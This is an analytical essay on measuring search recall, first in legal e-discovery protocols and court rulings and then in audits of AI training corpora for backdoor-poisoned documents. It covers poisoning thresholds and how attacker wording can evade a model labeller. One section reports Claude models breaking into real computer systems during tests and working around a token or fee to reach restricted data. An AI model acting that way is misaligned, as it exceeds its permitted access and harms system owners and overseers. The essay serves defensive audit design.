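An experiment with documents from a lawsuit over a train accident shows why a court shouldn't rely on a lawyer's impression of a search. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, had the two lawyers who led the defence write 51 requests for information. Two paralegals turned each request into keyword searches of almost 40,000 documents. The lawyers could ask for as many revisions as they liked, and a search ended only when they stated in writing that they were satisfied. They had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and that all of that 75% was essential to the defence.

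For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection would have taken too many labels. Blair and Maron instead sampled the parts of the unretrieved files where they expected to find misses. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results. Over the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are upper limits, because relevant documents in the unsampled parts of the collection did not count as misses.

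The searches failed mainly because nobody could predict the words in the missing documents. The paralegals had searched for "accident", but people involved in it, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". One device appeared under five names, and Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names from document to document before they ran out of time.

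The size of the collection made this worse. A search for one common word could return thousands of documents, so the searchers required several words at once. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of each useful word, and each word has a 70% chance of appearing in a given relevant document. If these chances are independent, a search that requires five such words finds the document with probability 0.7^10, or less than 3%.

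### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In 2018, a federal court in Illinois set out a sampling test for a lawsuit over chicken prices. The test is in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018), which Maura Grossman also signed as special master, an expert whom the court appoints to handle such disputes. It applies once a party believes that it has found substantially all the relevant documents:

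1. The party divides its collection into documents that the review marked relevant, documents that a person read and marked irrelevant, and documents that the software excluded from human review.
2. It draws 500 random documents from those marked relevant, 500 from those marked irrelevant and 2,000 from those the software excluded. If people read everything, it draws 2,500 from those marked irrelevant instead.
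3. It mixes the 3,000 documents and removes every sign of where each came from and how anyone had labelled it.
4. A lawyer who knows the case labels all of them.
5. The party gives its opponent and the special master a table of the labels, the recall estimate, and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that it had not already handed over, except privileged ones.
6. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review the decision.

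The sample of documents marked irrelevant can expose reviewers' mistakes like those in the Redgrave comparison.

To estimate recall, the party scales each sample up to the size of its group. Suppose a review of a million documents produced these results:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
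| Read and marked irrelevant | 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Excluded by the software | 800,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 16,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 / (90,000 + 10,000 + 16,000), or 78%. The order doesn't require a margin of error. With this many finds, the normal approximation is adequate and gives a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 81%.

If the lawyer had found nothing relevant in a sample of 2,000 excluded documents, the elusion rate could be as high as 0.15%, by the formula for a zero-find audit. That would mean up to about 1,200 relevant documents among the 800,000 excluded. A court can easily accept this when the review has found 90,000. But the sample is almost useless for finding a few decisive documents. If ten of them were among the 800,000, the sample would miss all ten 97.5% of the time.

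According to the order, a recall estimate of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review can be adequate below that range or inadequate within it. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are important and whether they add anything to what the review found. If many do, the review continues and the party repeats the test. The order doesn't adjust for these repeated chances to pass.

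The protocol also has a large gap, because it covers only the documents that remain after keyword searches and other filters have narrowed the collection. It assumes someone has already established that this narrower collection is complete. Blair and Maron's searches lost most of the relevant documents at that stage. If keywords had kept 70% of the relevant documents in the example, overall recall would be 70% × 78%, or about 54%, but the validation sample would still give 78%.

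### The peanut farmers order

Two years later, a federal court in Virginia adopted much of the same text for a lawsuit brought by peanut farmers. *Validation Protocol Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) repeats the 70% to 80% range and the instruction to weigh the novelty and importance of whatever the review missed. It also keeps the blind labelling and the assumption that the collection is complete.

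The party instead draws 300 documents from those marked relevant and puts everything else into one group, whether a person or the software rejected it. It then samples enough of that group to bring the margin of error on recall to at most three percentage points at 95% confidence, but it never has to label more than 2,500 documents from the group. A footnote cites Webber's work on recall intervals for the methods of calculating the margin.

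In practice, the cap may matter more than the margin. In the million-document example, the second group would contain 900,000 documents, 26,000 of them relevant. Even with 2,500 labels, the margin would be about four percentage points. Combining the two kinds of rejected document also makes it harder to tell whether the software or the reviewers caused the misses, which a party needs to know to repair the review.

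### A recall target that United met

Agreeing on a minimum recall doesn't prevent every dispute. In a lawsuit over airfares, United Airlines agreed with the plaintiffs to aim for an estimated recall of at least 75%, and higher if it could do so with reasonable precision and effort. One business day before its deadline in April 2018, it reported a recall of 85% and a precision of 58% on its control set, a group of labelled documents used to measure the software's performance. *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018) describes the dispute that followed.

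The agreement also required United to supply the counts from a separate validation sample, from which the plaintiffs calculated a recall of 97.4% and a precision of 16.7%. After months of correspondence, United said that it had reported the control set figures incorrectly and that the correct ones matched the validation sample. Only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents it had handed over were relevant. The plaintiffs could not finish reading them in time, even with 70 lawyers, so the judge granted their request for six more months. She found that they could not have foreseen the problem, but did not decide whether the precision was acceptable.

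United had therefore easily met the recall target, and the dispute was about the irrelevant documents it had also handed over. Any party can reach 100% recall by handing over everything. The plaintiffs discovered the error only because they were entitled to the counts as well as United's summary. A recall of 97.4% is far above what courts usually expect, but it still implies that the review missed about 16,000 relevant documents.

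### The 2026 ruling on generative AI review

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in the Northern District of California, LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and then run Relativity aiR, the language-model tool from the Redgrave comparison, on the remaining 204,444 documents. The tool would make the final decision on relevance, and people would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword searches, require LinkedIn to run the tool on the complete files of 19 employees, and make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results.

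Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in an order signed on June 30, 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her reasons. The plaintiffs had not shown that any of the 25 searches was too narrow, and the files of two employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes. Beeler treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review. The parties' existing agreement required them only to disclose their use of such a tool, and LinkedIn had done so. Courts disfavour "discovery on discovery", meaning demands to examine how an opponent searched, unless the requesting party identifies a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents in the review.

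ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* observes that only the party that holds the excluded documents can measure the elusion rate. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence that LinkedIn's production is incomplete before they can get the figures that would best show this. They can look for indirect signs, such as an email thread with missing replies or a document that another source has and LinkedIn did not hand over.

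Two lawyers at DLA Piper, one of them a retired judge who approved an early form of technology-assisted review in 2012, call the ruling the first federal decision to accept generative AI as the final decision-maker. But nobody in the case had objected to that role, and the order doesn't bind other courts. It also contains no finding on the tool's accuracy. DLA Piper (2026) still recommends measuring elusion, precision and recall, even when an opponent can't compel their disclosure.

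Parties can get much more disclosure by agreeing on it in advance. A week after Beeler signed her order, another judge in the same district approved the agreement in *James v. Cerebras*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each side must disclose the models it uses, every prompt, any later change to a prompt, and the kinds of file it keeps away from the AI. It must also label a random sample of the excluded documents, large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) notes that this is nearly the same information the *Schulte* plaintiffs failed to obtain.

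The Cerebras agreement's numerical standard is weak, however. The sample is about 2,400 documents, and the parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. If only 3% of the collection is relevant, a tool that excludes every document meets that standard even though its recall is zero.

### Whether missed documents contain anything new

If a review misses 20% of the relevant documents, the other side may still learn every relevant fact from the remaining 80%. Roitblat (2022), in *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*, argues that this usually happens. The same fact tends to appear in many documents, so it is lost only if the search misses all of them.

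His larger study used about 12 million web pages that a commercial system had sorted into 64 topics. He treated every page as relevant, shuffled the pages 2,000 times, and counted how many pages it took each time to see every topic. In 95% of the shuffles, 2.2 million pages were enough, or a recall of 18.4%.

Roitblat also calculates the risk for a review that finds 50,000 relevant documents and misses another 50,000. A topic that occurs in 0.006% of relevant documents has a 5% chance of being absent from those found and a 95% chance of appearing among those missed. He multiplies the two to get 4.75% and concludes that, even at 50% recall, searching further has less than a 5% chance of finding significant new information.

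That conclusion is too general, because the 4.75% applies to one topic of that frequency, with about six documents on average. If exactly *k* documents contain a topic and the search misses documents at random, then

chance of missing the whole topic = (1 − recall)^*k*

| Documents on the topic | Chance of missing them all at 50% recall | At 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 4% |
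| 5 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 17 | Under 0.001% | Practically zero |

The rarest topic in Roitblat's web pages appeared on about 17 pages, or about one in 714,000, so the study could not show what happens to a fact that only one or two documents contain. A case may also involve several such facts. If ten facts each appear in only one document, a search with 80% recall misses at least one of them 89% of the time.

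A more serious problem is the assumption of random shuffling, under which documents on the same topic are no more likely to be missed together than any others. A search tends to miss documents for a reason they share. If everyone who knew about a bribe used the same code word, a search without that word could miss all 17 documents as easily as one. The people involved in the accident in Blair and Maron's study had similarly avoided the obvious word.

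Roitblat has some evidence from real classifiers, from a smaller study of several thousand messages, some of which expressed subtle prejudice. Two classifiers with about 80% recall missed individual messages but none of the 100 topics that an algorithm had derived from the text. This supports his argument for ordinary topics, but nobody had worded the messages to escape a classifier. He also explicitly excludes cases where reviewers read a document without understanding it, such as messages that used "chocolates" to mean bribes.

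Roitblat also suggests that 20% recall may have been enough in the 1985 case, since the lawyers were satisfied. But they were satisfied because they thought they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, and the true figure astonished them.

Roitblat's argument doesn't apply to poisoned documents, even where it is right about lawsuits. A lawyer who has one copy of a memo loses little by missing the other copies. In a training corpus, 250 copies of one poisoned template contain nothing new after the first, but together they may plant a backdoor.

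### What a corpus audit can borrow

Blind labelling transfers directly to corpus searches. An auditor can mix flagged documents, documents that labellers rejected and documents from the excluded pool, without telling the labeller which group each came from. This prevents the labeller from under-reporting relevant documents in the excluded pool, where each one counts against the search. The excluded pool has to include everything that reaches the model, because an audit that starts after a keyword filter has the same gap as the legal protocols.

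The two California cases show the value of agreeing on a protocol in advance. Before the search begins, a developer and an outside auditor can settle the definition, the sample sizes, the passing score and what happens after a failure. If they wait until the results are in, the developer has a strong incentive to refuse an inconvenient test.

Disclosure should cover the raw counts and the missed documents, since recall doesn't measure whether the misses were trivial. A developer can't publish weapon instructions or an effective poisoned document, but it can show them to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

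An independent expert matters more in a corpus audit than in court. Under the Broiler Chicken order, the lawyer who labels the sample may work for the party whose review is being tested, and may have taken part in that review. The safeguards are that the lawyer isn't told where each document came from, the opposing party has a strong interest in finding misses, and a special master can order more work. A developer that audits its own corpus has no such opponent, so someone independent should draw the sample, keep the record of where each document came from, and decide whether the audit has passed.

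The numerical standards don't transfer, as a comparison with the audit of a billion documents shows.

| | Court practice | Corpus audit for backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review | 80% recall leaves 250 of 1,250 poisoned documents |
| Tolerance of misses | Duplicates and marginal documents matter little | Every copy counts towards the limit |
| Sample of excluded documents | About 2,000 | 11.8 million, with no finds, to certify fewer than 250 misses |

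## A training-data audit worked from start to finish

Researchers and developers have already searched AI data on this scale. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators on LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to images on the open web, according to 404 Media. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material using four methods much like those used on text. Cryptographic hashes find exact copies of known files, and perceptual hashes find resized or lightly edited copies. Nearest-neighbour queries and classifiers can find images that nobody has catalogued.

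The search found many hundreds of known images and new candidates that outside parties then verified. DailyAI's *Stanford researchers identify illicit child imagery in the LAION dataset* (2023) reports more than 3,200 suspected images, of which over 1,000 were later confirmed.

LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it down and later released a cleaned version. 404 Media reports that LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations, including 1,008 that the Stanford audit had found. If all 2,236 were relevant, finding those 1,008 gave a recall of at most about 45%.

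The overlap between the two searches is a poor basis for estimating the remaining misses, because the searches may well not have been independent. The later lists contained all 1,008 of the earlier finds, so the capture-recapture formula puts the total at 2,236 and the misses at zero. But the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped supply those lists and had also worked on the Stanford audit, so the lists may well have included the audit's finds for that reason. LAION's scientific lead, Jenia Jitsev, claimed only that the new version was free of links to suspected material known to its partners. That is complete recall for a list, the same guarantee that exact search gives for a string. Showing that fewer than 1,000 other such images remained among five billion would require checking about 15 million at random and finding none.

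### Anthropic's search of its own records

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's actions) from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped choose the transcripts had overlooked a set from other tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in the missing set. No sample of the 141,000 could have revealed that incident. The legal protocols have the same weakness when they assume the collection is complete.

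Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it designed the scan. Had they been a random sample of serious incidents, finding all four would show with 95% confidence that the scan's recall was at least 47%. Bounding the number of missed incidents by sampling would take a lot of labeling, because even a few incidents matter. To certify that fewer than ten remain among the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over, an auditor would have to label about 122 million of them and find no incidents.

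Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers less severe behaviour. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around a token or a fee to reach restricted data. The report says that the cases "identified to date" had minimal impact, which does not cover cases nobody has found.

### Fixing the definition and the search

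The developer with a corpus of a billion documents wants to make a stronger claim, that fewer than 250 poisoned documents remain in the data the model will train on. The audit starts with a definition:

A document is poisoned if it contains a cue with no ordinary meaning in its context, followed by a response that the context does not explain. The cue might be an odd phrase or a random string, and the response might be gibberish, a change of language or a command to run.

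A manual that lists error codes and their remedies is not poisoned under this definition, because each remedy has an ordinary connection to its code. Two people apply the definition to a few hundred documents outside the audit, and the auditor revises it until the two mostly agree. The developer splits long files into pieces of at most 2,000 tokens and counts each piece as a document, so that a long poisoned page can't count as a single miss.

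Next, the developer tunes the search however it likes, using whatever labels it has. The tuned search flags 10 million documents and leaves 990 million. The developer deletes every flagged document, so the relevant ones among them can't reach the model, even if a labeller would have missed them.

An outside auditor then records cryptographic hashes of the corpus, the search program and the list of flagged documents. Any later change would alter a hash. The auditor generates the random numbers that determine the sample only after recording the hashes. If the developer knew the sample in advance, it could clean only those documents.

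The auditor also writes down what will happen if the sample contains a relevant document. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's default workflow, "audit and stop," the auditor opens the sample once, reports the result and ends the certification, whether or not the search has passed.

### Testing the labeller

A language model will read the sample, and an expert will check every document the model marks as poisoned. The auditor has to measure the sensitivity of this whole procedure, because the expert may wrongly reject some poisoned documents that the model finds.

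To get test documents like those still in the pool, the auditor has another model write poisoned documents in many styles and runs the frozen search on each until the search has missed 300. The auditor then gives these 300 to the labeller, unmarked and mixed with ordinary documents. Suppose the labeller recognises 270 of them.

The plain estimate of sensitivity is 90%, but the labeller may have scored that high by chance. The auditor splits the 5% error allowance between this test and the sample of the pool, 2.5% each. If sensitivity were below 86.03%, a score of 270 or more would occur less than 2.5% of the time, so the auditor uses 86.03% as the lower bound on sensitivity.

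### Calculating the sample size

Let *f* be the share of the pool that the auditor samples. A poisoned document in the pool comes to light only if the auditor draws it and the labeller recognises it, which happens with probability 0.8603*f*. If 250 poisoned documents remain, the chance that none comes to light is at most

(1 − 0.8603*f*)^250

The auditor needs this to be no more than 2.5%:

- 0.025^(1/250) is 0.98535, so 0.8603*f* must be at least 0.01465.
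- Dividing by 0.8603 gives *f* = 1.703%.
- 1.703% of 990 million is about 16.9 million documents.

The auditor rounds this up to 17 million. If the labeller finds nothing in them, the largest number of missed items consistent with the sample is 247.

The auditor can choose the sample size after seeing the labeller's score, because the score contains no information about which documents the random draw will select. Replacing the equal split with 0.5% for the labeller test and 4.5% for the sample would lower the assumed sensitivity to 84.7% but reduce the sample to about 14.4 million documents. Testing more known positives helps less. If the labeller had recognised 2,700 of 3,000, the auditor would still need 16.3 million documents.

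The limit of 247 depends on three assumptions, apart from the audit following its plan:

1. The labeller recognises, on average, at least 86% of the poisoned documents in the pool.
2. Its errors on different documents are independent.
3. The expert's final decision to reject a marked document is wrong no more often than in the test.

The third is part of the first, but it is easy to break, for instance if a tired expert starts to reject documents more quickly than during the test. The first is the most doubtful, because a model wrote the test documents and a real attacker may write differently. If the labeller recognised only 60% of the attacker's documents, the same clean sample would be consistent with up to 356 of them. At 20%, the limit would be 1,072. At 2%, which is roughly the rate at which safety screens flagged the false-fact data in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments, it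 would be about 10,700.

### What the labels cost

The cost of labelling with the model depends on the number of documents, the tokens per document and the price per token. If documents average 1,000 tokens and the instructions add 500 to each, 17 million documents come to 25.5 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, labelling the documents costs $25,500, ignoring the model's short answers. A model at ten times that price would cost $255,000. A person who spent a minute on each document would need about 140 years of full-time work.

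Checking the model's false alarms may cost as much as the model. If the model wrongly marks one harmless document in 1,000, the expert has to read 17,000 documents. At a minute each, that takes 283 hours, or about $28,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

The developer can meet the limit of 250 without labelling the flagged set, since it deletes those documents anyway. To report recall as well, it has to know how many of them were poisoned. Having the model label all 10 million costs another $15,000. It also takes more expert time, because documents suspicious enough to flag will probably cause more false alarms. If the expert confirms 750, recall is at least 750/(750 + 247), or 75%. Any poisoned documents that the labeller overlooks in the flagged set can only raise the true recall.

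At these prices, the developer could also have the model read all 990 million documents for about $1.5 million. If it found nothing, the same formula would give an upper limit of one missed document. That figure isn't credible because the formula assumes independent errors, and an attacker who finds one wording that the model misreads can use it 250 times. Once a model does the reading, setting a strict limit therefore depends more on better evidence about what the labeller can't recognise than on money.

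### Changing the plan

The following table shows how the sample changes with the target and the plan. All figures use the same labeller score and assumed price.

| Plan | Documents to label | Cost of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 250 misses, no finds allowed | 17 million | $25,500 |
| The same, but one find allowed | 25.4 million | $38,000 |
| The same as the first, with a second round in reserve | 20 million per round | $30,000 per round |
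| Fewer than 100 misses, no finds allowed | 41.7 million | $63,000 |
| Fewer than 250 misses in a corpus ten times as large | 170 million | $255,000 |

Suppose the auditor has chosen the first plan and the expert confirms one poisoned document in the sample. The upper limit on the number of missed documents rises from 247 to 374, including the one found, so the audit fails to meet its target and the auditor reports the weaker limit. If the labeller's true sensitivity were 90%, even a search that had missed only 50 documents would fail in this way 54% of the time.

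The developer can use the document to find others like it by searching for the same cue. It can then delete what it finds and ask for another audit, but that audit needs a new sample and some of the 5% error allowance. A developer who expects to repair the search should therefore pay for the third plan, whose two rounds each use 1.25% of the allowance. The second plan is simpler but more expensive than a single round of the third, and it passes only if the labeller finds no more than one poisoned document.

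### Grouping near-duplicates

Many of the 990 million documents will be near-copies of each other. Suppose MinHash sorts them into 400 million groups. To avoid labeling the same text many times, the auditor might sample groups and label one document from each. If the auditor sampled 6.8 million groups and found no poison, they could certify that fewer than 250 groups contain any.

Sampling groups doesn't answer the developer's question, because one group could contain 250 copies of a single poisoned template, enough to plant a backdoor, and the auditor would have only a 1.7% chance of drawing that group. If the auditor samples documents instead, the same template has 250 chances to enter the sample.

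The developer can justify the smaller sample by deleting the duplicates before training. If it keeps one document from each group and trains the model on those 400 million, then 6.8 million labels, costing about $10,000, are enough to certify that the training corpus contains fewer than 250 poisoned documents. The template now counts once because only one copy remains. Copies that the attacker has edited enough to escape MinHash remain in the corpus, and each counts as a separate document.

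If the developer has a reason to keep the duplicates, the auditor can still draw 17 million documents and then label only one from each group of duplicates in the sample. This saves labels without making a large group less likely to appear. But a labelling mistake then applies to every copy. Labelling the copies separately would help only if the labeller could get one copy wrong and the next one right.

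### A corpus ten times as large

With 10 billion documents and the same 1% flagged, the excluded pool contains 9.9 billion. A sample of 17 million is now consistent with up to 2,495 misses. Since about 250 documents can plant a backdoor whatever the size of the corpus, the developer has to keep the limit at 250 misses, which requires labeling 170 million documents. At the same rate of false alarms, the expert would have to read 170,000 documents, which would take about 17 months of full-time work.

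The audit may still become cheaper relative to training. If the developer keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus ten times as large requires a model ten times as large. Training then takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power, while labelling costs only ten times as much.

### A specimen certificate

If the original audit finds nothing in its 17 million documents, the auditor could write:

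> This certificate covers a training corpus of 990 million documents, each no longer than 2,000 tokens. The auditor holds a cryptographic hash that identifies the corpus. The developer had already deleted 10 million documents that its search flagged, and an expert confirmed 750 of those as poisoned. A document counts as poisoned if it contains a cue with no ordinary meaning in its context, followed by a response that the context does not explain. The full definition is attached, with examples. After the search, the auditor drew 17 million documents from the corpus at random. A language model read all of them, and an expert checked every document the model marked as poisoned but confirmed none. The auditor also tested the same model and expert on 300 poisoned documents that the search had missed, and they recognised 270. These test documents came from a language model, not from real attacks.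 On this evidence, at most 247 poisoned documents remain in the corpus, and the search found at least 75% of the total. An audit like this states a false limit at most 5% of the time, provided that the model and expert recognise at least 86% of the poisoned documents in the corpus and that their mistakes on different documents are independent. The certificate does not cover harmful documents outside the definition, documents that are harmful only in combination, or text added to the corpus later. It also does not establish that 247 poisoned documents are too few to plant a backdoor. In published experiments 100 were too few and 250 were enough, and nobody tested the numbers in between.

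A developer could instead announce that "no harmful documents were found" in the sample. That would also be true if the auditor had sampled only 3,000 documents, in which case, with the same labeller and confidence level, the corpus could still contain up to 1.4 million poisoned ones. It would also be true if the labeller couldn't recognise poisoned documents at all.
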